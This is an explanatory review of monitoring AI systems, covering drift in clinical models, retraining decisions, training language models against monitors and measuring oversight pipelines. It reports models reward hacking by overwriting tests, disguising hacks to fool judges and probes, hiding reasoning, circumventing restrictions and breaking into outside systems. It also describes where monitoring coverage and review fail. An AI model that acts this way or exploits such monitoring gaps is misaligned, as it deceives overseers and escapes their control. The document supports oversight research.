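In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) studied 90,581 chest X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. Their drift score combines changes in the images' appearance, the accompanying records and the model's outputs. It compares each 30-day window with a reference period in late 2019 and doesn't require correct answers for examinations after that period. The score rose sharply in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic reached the hospital, and stayed high.

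The researchers then measured accuracy using labels that a language model had extracted from radiologists' reports. The model's accuracy at spotting an enlarged heart was within its normal range in 71% of windows when the drift score was below its alarm level, but in only 5% when the score was above it. But accuracy on cloudy areas in the lungs improved during the pandemic, and accuracy on collapsed lungs never left its normal range, which was very wide. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. It is a good reason to collect correct answers, but doesn't justify retraining by itself.

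Whether a model has become worse depends on how people use it. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the index for patients' main complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023. The model still ranked patients by their chance of admission about as well as before, but its probabilities became less accurate. Its forecasts of daily bed needs were off by 7.4 beds on average, compared with 0.04 in the training data. Models usually do better on their training data, so drift doesn't explain the whole gap. But a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed a problem that mattered for planning beds.

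### When correct answers arrive late

A radiologist's report can show within hours whether a brain-bleed detector was right. The veterans' model predicts events over 90 days, so its accuracy figures are always at least three months out of date. With a coding agent, people may never find out whether an odd change to a program caused harm.

An organisation can shorten the wait by having experts judge a random sample of cases. The sample must include cases the monitor did not flag, because flagged cases alone can't reveal what it misses. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that when a tool clears normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should still read a random selection of them, because the usual audits of disagreements between radiologists and the tool are no longer possible.

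Small samples can reveal only large changes. If the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 100 cases estimates it to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about 1.4. Dolin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a drop in performance would matter, then testing whether the measured drop exceeds that amount. This avoids alarms about declines that are real but too small to affect anyone.

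### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Waiting longer doesn't help if people have changed the outcome by acting on the prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a mistake. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of them would have had low blood pressure without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those 60 cases. The model's measured precision is then 30%, although 60% of its warnings were justified, and a hospital could withdraw the model because the treatment it prompted made it look inaccurate.

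Conversely, a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore give only palliative care, the patient may die for lack of treatment, and the prediction will look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do this kind of harm without its measured performance falling.

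The brain-bleed detector can influence the radiologist whose report serves as the correct answer, even though it can't change whether a scan shows bleeding. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. The people who provide correct answers for monitoring should therefore not see the model's output first.

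For models that predict future events, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose a cumulative-sum chart that uses only patients who received no extra treatment. These patients are mostly low-risk, so their overall accuracy would be misleading. The method instead compares patients with the same predicted risk:

1. Use an initial group of untreated patients to estimate how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk.
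2. For each new untreated patient i, subtract this expected risk pᵢ from the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
3. Add up the differences from every possible starting point s to the present t, and keep the largest total. In its simplest form, this is C(t) = maximum over s of |Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)|, with the sum running from s to t.
4. Simulate many sequences of outcomes in which nothing changes, and set the alarm limit so that only a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm.

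The method works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It can also work if that choice creates a bias, as long as the bias stays constant. In a simulation where the bias did not stay constant, the chance of detecting a change fell by up to 30%.

In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. This greatly delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated. It made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike.

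Feng and colleagues then applied the chart to past records for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, although the change appears from the chart to have begun in May. The researchers accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The method assumes outcomes are known immediately, so an outcome that takes 90 days to observe would have delayed the alarm further.

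Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, used simulations to compare six procedures that account for treatment with one that ignores it. The one that ignores treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other settings. The most sensitive procedures checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, though their results are harder to interpret than a change in average precision.

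Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that these charts show whether performance has changed but not by how much. They propose correcting the measured figures instead:

corrected precision = measured precision − (model's effect on the outcome rate)/(share of patients flagged)

In the sepsis example, the model flags 10% of 1,000 patients and prevents 30 cases, an effect of −0.03. The corrected precision is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 60%, which matches the true precision. The model's effect is hard to estimate because this requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and Ansari and colleagues have tested it only in simulations.

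Assigning predictions at random is a more direct way to test whether predictions change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before deployment and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. By their formula, detecting a difference between outcome rates of 30% and 20% takes about 144 cases per group, and detecting one between 22% and 20% takes about 3,200. Samples of these sizes would still detect the difference only about half the time. Random predictions are much easier to justify for product recommendations than for medical care.

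### Charting disagreement with an automated judge

Written output may have no recorded outcome. A medical AI scribe, for example, drafts notes of consultations, and another model may judge whether each note is complete and safe. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians review a sample of the judged notes and use a cumulative-sum chart to track how often they disagree with the judge. A company could do the same with its transcript monitor by having people read randomly chosen transcripts before they see the monitor's verdicts.

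Disagreement may rise because the judge's developer updated the underlying model, the scribe started making new mistakes, or clinicians are seeing different patients. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled can show whether the judge has changed. But old notes can't show how well it handles new kinds of cases, so clinicians still need to review recent ones.

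The overall rate of disagreement can also hide the most dangerous errors. In a constructed example by Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes. Five are false alarms, and the other five are the only unsafe notes in the set, which the judge passed. A team should therefore keep a separate chart for notes that the judge passed but clinicians considered unsafe.

Abou Mrad and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and it could be slow to raise an alarm. Suppose disagreement is normally 10%, and a team sets the chart's total to rise when disagreement exceeds 15%. If disagreement jumps to 20%, the total grows by only about 0.05 per reviewed note, so a team that reviews ten notes a week could wait weeks or months for the alarm.

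## Deciding when to retrain and on what data

A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but retraining isn't always the right response. If a software update has filled blank fields with zeros, a model retrained on the new records will learn the false zeros as if they were real values. If a hospital changed its admission guideline last week, too few patients have known outcomes for a model to learn the new pattern. A retrained model can also perform worse than the one it replaces.

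### Three gates before retraining

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a procedure that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and going back to the previous model. It allows retraining only when three conditions, called gates, hold at the same time:

1. Drift detected: a drift detector has raised an alarm and estimated when the change began.
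2. Enough labels: at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, meaning known correct answers. The window starts at the estimated change, so the new model doesn't learn from outdated cases.
3. Measured degradation: the current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

If the detector raises an alarm but another gate fails, the software alerts a person, keeps the current model running and monitors it more closely. If the gate failed because labels were missing, retraining can still go ahead if they arrive while the alarm is active.

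To measure degradation, the software compares accuracy on the latest 500 labelled cases with accuracy on 1,000 cases from before the change. It leaves out the 200 cases just before the estimated change because a detector reacts only after some errors have occurred, so its estimate may be late. On a test stream with one abrupt change, leaving them out reduced the error in the earlier accuracy figure from 8.1 points to 0.3. On a stream where old patterns kept returning, the error was still 31 points, too large for a 5-point threshold to be useful.

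Waiting for labels delays retraining. Suppose a hospital reads 100 head scans a day and gets the correct labels eight days later. With the study's window of 2,700 cases, it needs 1,890 labelled scans, so it can't start retraining until about 27 days after the change.

### Trying out the new model

The new model then goes through a two-stage trial. It handles one case in five until 300 of those cases have labels, then every case until another 600 do, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The software rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by a set margin, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. A hospital could make the trial safer by first running the new detector in the background, so that its answers don't reach radiologists.

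To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also do better on the cases where exactly one of the two is right:

z = (cases only the new model got right − cases only the old model got right) / √(total of both)

The new model replaces the old one if z is at least 1. If only the new model is right on 60 cases and only the old model is right on 45, z is 15/√105, or about 1.5, so the new model is adopted. If those counts are 55 and 50, z is about 0.5 and the old model stays. This test is lenient, since a new model that was no better would pass about 16% of the time.

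After a rollback, the software pauses retraining to avoid repeating the mistake. If the new model was simply worse, the pause lasts 1,500 cases, or less if clean, labelled data are available and accuracy falls sharply. If the data were corrupted, the pause lasts up to 5,000 cases but ends once 200 cases in a row look clean. With a single fixed pause, retraining could still be paused when real drift arrives. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream in which this happened, and the fixed pause lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They designed that stream after their planned test had found no benefit, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

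The whole cycle takes about 6,390 cases, or 64 days at the example hospital. If conditions change again within that time, the new model may be out of date before it takes over.

### Thirteen streams and six alternatives

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the procedure on eight real streams of data, including weather and airline records, and five streams made by adding drift or corruption to real ones. They compared it with six alternatives:

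- doing nothing
- retraining on a fixed schedule
- retraining at every drift alarm
- sending alerts only
- retraining at every alarm, with the staged trial
- retraining at an alarm only if the expected gain exceeded the cost

Each approach scored one point per correct prediction and lost points for every retrain, alert and rollback. The deduction for an alert was 5% of that for a retrain, and the deduction for a rollback was 20%.

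The results did not support the main hypothesis, which was that the full procedure would never do meaningfully worse than simpler approaches and would do much better in difficult conditions. When a retrain was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every alarm had the highest or joint highest average score on every stream. The full procedure clearly beat all three of doing nothing, scheduled retraining and retraining at every alarm on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining fell within a certain range.

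| Stream | Cost of one retrain, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Corrupted data followed by real drift (constructed) | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover (real) | 146 to 1,706 |
| Gradual drift (constructed) | 162 to 1,984 |
| Abrupt drift (constructed) | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, the procedure loses more by waiting than it saves on retraining, and above them it is better not to retrain at all. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether one existed varied between runs. The comparison also leaves out the alternative that weighs the burden of retraining against its expected gain. When each retrain was counted as equal to 100 wrong predictions, the full procedure beat that alternative on 5 of the 13 streams and lost on 8.

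If retraining and retesting a detector cost £50,000 and an average error cost £200, one retrain would cost as much as 250 errors, which is within all four ranges. A company whose automated process costs £50 per retrain would be far below them and should probably retrain often. Because the ranges vary so much between streams, either organisation would benefit from replaying its own past data before choosing.

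Removing the staged trial, and with it the option to roll back, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining took few resources, because the trial had rejected many new models that would have helped. Even on a stream with subtle corruption, chosen to show the value of rollback, the full procedure made about 26,000 more errors in 539,000 predictions than retraining at every alarm.

These scores treat all errors as equally harmful, so they barely reflect the benefit of a trial that prevents a rare but disastrous update. They also leave out some drawbacks of unnecessary updates. Before the researchers introduced any drift, the full procedure retrained only an eighth to a third as often as retraining at every alarm. Avoiding unnecessary updates matters more when each new version needs new safety tests or a regulator's approval.

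### Diagnosing the change first

Retraining can also waste labels when the inputs have changed but the model still handles them well. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, describes a monitor that identifies the kind of drift before anyone acts. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a case comes from a reference period or a recent one. One sees only the inputs, while the other also sees the correct answer. If the inputs are enough to guess the period, the inputs have changed. If the answer improves the guess, the relation between inputs and answers has changed too. In terms of information theory,

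I(period; input and answer) = I(period; input) + I(period; answer, given the input)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term is zero when only the inputs have moved.

The monitor recommends retraining if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and keeping or recalibrating the model if only the inputs have changed. When the two periods have almost no similar cases, it reports that it can't compare them and recommends collecting more data. Oda tested these responses on simulated streams.

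| Response | Accuracy, decision threshold changed | Accuracy, rule changed | Accuracy, only inputs changed | Labels used when only inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain at every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Diagnose first | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

Under real drift, retraining raised accuracy by up to 25.8 points. When only the inputs had changed, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy by 0.2 points. If a radiologist needed five minutes to label each scan, that many labels would take 167 hours.

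The saving depends on the model staying accurate on the new inputs, as it did in the simulation. A brain-bleed detector trained on adults could fail on babies even though bleeding means the same thing in both. Keeping the detector unchanged would then be a mistake, even if the diagnosis that only the inputs changed was correct. A hospital should label a small sample of the new cases and check the detector's accuracy on them before deciding whether to retrain.

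Diagnosis is also slower when labels are late. In one test, the monitor detected real drift after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately and after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

### The bias in reviewed alerts

The easiest labels to get come from alerts that people have already reviewed. Retraining on these labels alone teaches the model to correct the errors its monitor detects, but not those the monitor misses.

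Suppose a detector misses 200 bleeds in 10,000 scans. Of these, 120 are close to the skull and 80 are very faint. The monitor's extra models detect most of the bleeds near the skull but, like the detector, tend to miss the faint ones.

| Bleeds the detector missed | Near the skull | Faint | Total | Share that are faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 108 | 4 | 112 | 4% |
| Not flagged | 12 | 76 | 88 | 86% |
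| All | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40% |

The hospital retrains on the reviewed scans, and the new version finds 90% of the missed bleeds near the skull but none of the faint ones. It fixes 108 of all 200 errors, or 54%, but counting only the reviewed alerts gives 97 of 112, or 87%. The number of alerts also drops, which makes the detector seem almost fixed, although it still misses 92 bleeds, 80 of them faint.

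The damage is greater if the hospital assumes the detector was right about every scan the monitor did not flag. The training data would then contain 88 bleeds labelled "no bleeding", which would train the detector to keep missing bleeds like these.

The remedy is to label some cases chosen at random. If the monitor flags 500 scans, radiologists could also read a random 500 of the 9,500 it did not flag. They would expect to find four or five missed bleeds, about four of them faint. Each scan in this sample represents 19 unflagged scans, so four faint bleeds would give an estimate of about 76 among all the unflagged scans. In general, each case should have a weight proportional to 1 divided by its chance of selection. Using the same weights in training also keeps the many difficult scans among the alerts from distorting the model's estimate of how common bleeding is.

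Four examples are too few to teach a detector much, and the estimate of 76 is rough (the true number could plausibly be about 20 to 195). But the hospital can use the examples to look for similar scans in its archive. It should also keep part of the random sample out of training, to test the new version on cases the monitor did not choose.

Random sampling works less well for rare faults. If 20 of a million agent transcripts are bad, a random sample of 500 will contain a bad one only about 1% of the time. A company can sample more heavily from agents with access to live systems, as long as it records each transcript's chance of selection and gives every transcript some chance. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automated retraining based only on overall measures can entrench feedback loops and harm particular groups, and suggest adding subgroup conditions to the gates.

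### Training a language model against its own monitor

With language models, a company can use the monitor's verdicts directly as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the company lowers the reward whenever the monitor flags an attempt, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't catch. Hidden misbehaviour may even earn more reward than good behaviour, because the model keeps whatever it gained by cheating.

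In an OpenAI study, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read another model's written reasoning and penalised the reward hacking it found there. According to the summary by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, such penalties can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning. The penalty makes the model less likely to write down a plan to cheat, but if cheating without a written plan still earns a high reward, training does not discourage the cheating itself.

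Wong and colleagues studied how this happens in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that solved coding problems without writing out its reasoning. A loophole in the task let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten training runs. When the researchers added a penalty from either an activation probe or a language model acting as judge, the model still learned to do it in most runs.

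The model learned to make its cheating look legitimate. It added an explanation after the code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with the judge, and the share of hacks that printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. In the three runs examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. With the probe, the model first exploited existing blind spots. Its activations then changed so that the probe scored the same text lower.

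The rewards help explain why evasion was advantageous. A successful hack earned 3.5 points before any penalty. With a penalty of 3 and a 90% chance of detection, it earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Hacking has the higher average reward when the chance of detection is below 75%. A model that finds a few phrases that tend to make the judge miss a hack can push the detection rate below that level.

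A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% of the time, but made their errors at random, worked as well as real ones or better, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

A company can also drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. When the probe did the flagging, this prevented the change in activations, but hacks that the probe already missed stayed in the training data with their full reward and continued to spread. Dropping attempts flagged by the judge brought no benefit. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but also increased the pressure to evade the monitor. In the harshest version, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

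In two other tasks, Wong and colleagues got better results by lowering the monitors' thresholds, adding easier problems, and either using a stronger judge or dropping the attempts that the probe flagged. In medical conversations, these changes reduced the model's tendency to agree with patients' wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In short biographies, the stronger judge cut the rate of made-up facts by 86 points, while the probe cut it by only 9. These gains might not carry over to larger models, which may be better at evading monitors.

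Penalties are more reliable when the developer can check directly whether the model cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) penalized attempts known to be hacks, which reduced hacking from 38% to 15% on one set of unfamiliar coding problems and from 14% to 3% on another. In a separate test, removing every hack from the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout. Developers rarely know this much about a deployed system's behaviour, but when a log or hidden test can prove that an agent cheated, that proof is a safer training signal than a judge's opinion.

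### Keeping some signals out of training

The case for keeping some signals out of retraining is that if a company trains a model until its monitor stops firing, the lack of alerts no longer shows that the fault is gone. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this line and gives a qualified defence of the practice.

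OpenAI has a policy against grading its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during reinforcement learning, but has broken it by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that an automated check found graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake that affected 8% of training episodes for three models, including Mythos.

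Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and the evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect. But if the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand graded attempts and received a lower reward each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning it without changing OpenAI's overall score. The review estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed this kind of evidence. It adds that training on final answers alone can change the written reasoning, so a ban on grading the reasoning doesn't fully protect it.

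In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that researchers should study training on a model's activations before ruling it out. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's actions but not on its activations. Unlike actions, activations might reveal whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. A developer who trains against one fixed probe may also be able to build a new one afterwards. Nanda is more worried about updating the probe repeatedly during training, which could teach the model to represent its intentions in a form that no probe can read.

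One reply to Nanda's post points out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still look for hidden faults in the written reasoning, and then in the activations. After training on the activations, the developer may have nowhere else to look. Nanda answers that different tools read activations in different ways, so some may still work when others fail.

Experiments give each side some support. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared two ways of training against monitors that read activations. When the monitor's score affected only the reward, hacking stayed low, and the monitor still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses afterwards. When the score was part of the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises, none of the four monitors tested flagged any of those responses. Training could then calculate exactly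 which changes to the activations would lower the score. But Wong and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward was enough to shift the activations, so that method isn't reliably safe either.

Further training may reverse some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to hide failed code from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the model's hacks. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict, without using any monitor's verdicts. Recall rose to 37.4%, while the false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks.

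On this evidence, a company that trains against one monitor should keep others out of training and use them to check the result. These should be different kinds of monitor from the one used in training, because evasion of one judge also worked on three others. For example, the company could train with a language model that judges answers, and check with system logs, written reasoning and activation probes. It also needs software to enforce this separation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both broke theirs unintentionally. Often the company can avoid the problem by using an alert to find the cause of a fault, such as a task with a loophole, and fixing that cause before the next training run.

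### Correcting a long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI made this kind of slow correction to a long-running internal model in 2026. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, although the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, wrote tests based on these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. According to OpenAI, improving the results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

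To test the new monitoring system, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The model may act differently each time, so a replay doesn't exactly repeat the original situation. Several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards, though it was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

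Mowshowitz praises the pause but argues that OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts and did not remove its motive for making them. On this view, fixing one incident after another risks teaching the model to hide its intentions, and it may sometimes be right to abandon the training run and start again. Mowshowitz concedes that this standard currently seems unreasonably high.

OpenAI's account can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't report how often the model tried to get around restrictions before and after the changes. Comparing those rates would show whether the tendency itself had weakened. The comparison would mean little unless OpenAI kept some of the original incidents out of both the new training and the tests that guided it.

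## Checking that the monitor and its reviewers work

A monitor's recall measures only one step in catching an agent's harmful action. Software has to record the action, the monitor has to flag it, a filter has to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to open the case and recognise the problem. Any of these steps can fail, so an organisation needs to measure all of them.

### Multiplying the stages

The share of bad cases that people act on is the product of the shares that get through each stage:

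share caught = coverage × monitor's recall × share the filter keeps × share reviewers escalate

The table uses the earlier example of a company with a million transcripts a week, of which 20 are bad. The earlier calculation assumed that the monitor received every transcript and that reviewers were always right, but this one drops both assumptions. Each share is calculated only from the bad cases that remained after the previous stage. To escalate a case means to judge it a real problem and pass it on for action.

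| Stage | Share of bad cases that get through | Bad cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives the transcript | 70% | 14 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 12.6 |
| The filter keeps the flag | 80% | 10.1 |
| A reviewer escalates the case | 75% | 7.6 |

The company's monitor has a recall of 90%, but the company catches 38% of its bad transcripts. Raising the monitor's recall to 100% would add less than one caught case a week. Full coverage would add 3.2 a week, and reviewers who never made a mistake would add 2.5.

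Coverage can be worse than it looks if bad cases are concentrated in activity the monitor doesn't receive. If the 70% of transcripts that reach the monitor contain only half of the bad ones, the company catches 27% of the bad ones. Something like this happened at Anthropic. According to the security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about half of the text from its common agent software reached the monitor that sees prompts, but the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic has since written that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

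Outside testers from METR have found gaps in the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

A company can test its monitors and reviewers together with seeded test cases, which are bad cases made for the test and mixed into ordinary activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. The flaws have to go into unmonitored activity too. In the example, a company that planted them only in monitored transcripts would measure a catch rate of 54% instead of 38%.

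With 100 seeded cases, the company could estimate the 38% to within about 10 percentage points. Only about 50 of those cases would reach a reviewer, so the estimate of the reviewers' 75% would be accurate to within about 12 points. Putting extra test cases directly into the review queue would make that second estimate more precise. Someone also needs to keep a list of every planted case, so that engineers can remove any backdoors before the code goes live and keep the test cases out of retraining data.

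### Measuring the delay

A case that people catch too late can do as much harm as one they miss. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of a review, and from the review to a fix. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another 2.5 hours.

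Almost 90% of the delay in that incident came after a person opened the case. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, while a reviewer with the authority and tools to stop the run immediately could have saved hours. A company that published only its time to detection would report 15 minutes. Anthropic's published figure, that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, also leaves out the time needed to fix the problem.

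The delay can grow quickly in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 cases a week, they would need almost two years to clear the backlog. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up, but it is unclear by how much. A company can find out by planting a large batch of related test cases on one day and measuring how long the last serious case waits for review.

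Average detection delays also leave out cases nobody has found yet. One Anthropic model gained access to outside systems in January 2026, and the company didn't discover this until August. Any average of the company's detection times calculated before then would have excluded this case, which had the longest delay.

### What published figures reveal

In its 2026 paper on offline monitoring, GovAI concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published enough for outsiders to judge how effective their monitoring is overall. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

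The published figures cover separate parts of the chain. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions), but a later filter can discard those flags. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the filter keeps 40% of those, only 36% of attacks reach a person. OpenAI's comparison with cases its employees reported doesn't measure the whole chain either.

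GovAI makes five recommendations. The table compares them with what the two companies have made public.

| Recommendation | Published so far |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Anthropic gives sampling rates by type of traffic but no total volume. OpenAI gives 99.9% for internal coding traffic. |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | In one Anthropic test, four of five did. |
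| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figures |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI gives times for some incidents. Anthropic gives a typical range. |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a model might attempt | Anthropic describes how it made its test cases. |

The first three recommendations would supply the numbers to multiply, but whether the second and third are informative depends on the fifth. Existing figures are far from enough. A result of four out of five, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, so some agents may run without suitable monitoring. The fourth recommendation would be more useful if it included the time until someone stops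 the harm, which was the longest part of the delay in OpenAI's incident.

Publishing more could help a misaligned model learn where the monitoring is weak. Anthropic withholds descriptions of specific weaknesses from its public reports to keep them out of search results and training data. This risk justifies keeping the details private, but an overall catch rate gives a model little help. Pistillo and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments and checks by independent assessors, who could see the details and confirm the overall figures.

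### How closely seeded cases resemble real failures

Seeded cases measure how well a monitor catches failures that resemble them. Before a company deploys a new agent, it has no examples of the harm that agent might do, so it has to guess what that harm would look like. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) studies how much the guess matters. An open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 27B, acts as a company's internal coding agent, and GPT-5.4 monitors it by reading the finished transcripts with a prompt supplied by OpenAI. The agent and the monitor stay the same while the method of producing attacks varies, which isolates that method's effect on the measured miss rate.

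Anthropic's April 2026 results also vary widely with the type of test. The monitor that read only agents' reasoning missed 28% of the role-played examples, but only 3% to 4% of the SHADE-Arena attempts. Length may explain part of the difference, because a full attempt gives the monitor several chances to notice something, while a single piece of reasoning gives it one. A company that tested only on the role-played examples could get a miss rate seven to nine times as high as a company that tested only on SHADE-Arena.

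Performance on synthetic cases can also improve without a matching improvement on real ones. When Anthropic switched to a monitor that reasons before giving its verdict, the share of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour that it flagged rose from 92% to 100%. But of seven internal transcripts that Anthropic had selected for reckless behaviour or security risk, the earlier version flagged six and the new one flagged five, missing two despite its perfect score on synthetic transcripts. The difference of one transcript between versions could easily be chance, and five out of seven is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 29% to 96%.

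Anthropic also tested new offline monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, on transcripts of the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The monitors caught every incident except the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

There are several ways to make test cases, and each has a different weakness.

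| Source of the test case | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | Can target a suspected gap | Slow, and limited to what the writer thinks of |
| A model writes it in the role of a misaligned agent | Cheap in large numbers | The misbehaviour may be too obvious |
| A model trained to misbehave produces it | Shows misbehaviour across a whole task | The developers chose the misbehaviour |
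| Engineers plant a flaw in a real transcript | The surrounding work is ordinary | The flaw may not fit what comes before and after |
| Engineers replay a past incident | The failure is known to be possible | Covers only failures that somebody found |

Using several kinds of test case reduces the chance that they all share a weakness. The company should report the result for each kind separately, because an average depends on how many cases of each kind were included. For planning, the lowest result is safer than the average. Each real failure that the monitor misses should also become a new test case, although the monitor will do well on that case once engineers have adjusted it to catch that failure.

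Models trained to misbehave can also test other safeguards. Anthropic trained one to put flaws into code under certain conditions. The company's pre-release audit missed this behavior but its monitoring detected it, which is some evidence that each check can catch problems the other misses.

### What a random audit can rule out

Reading randomly chosen transcripts avoids the problem of realism, because any bad cases it finds are real. The difficulty is that clean results prove little about rare failures. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

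p = 3/n

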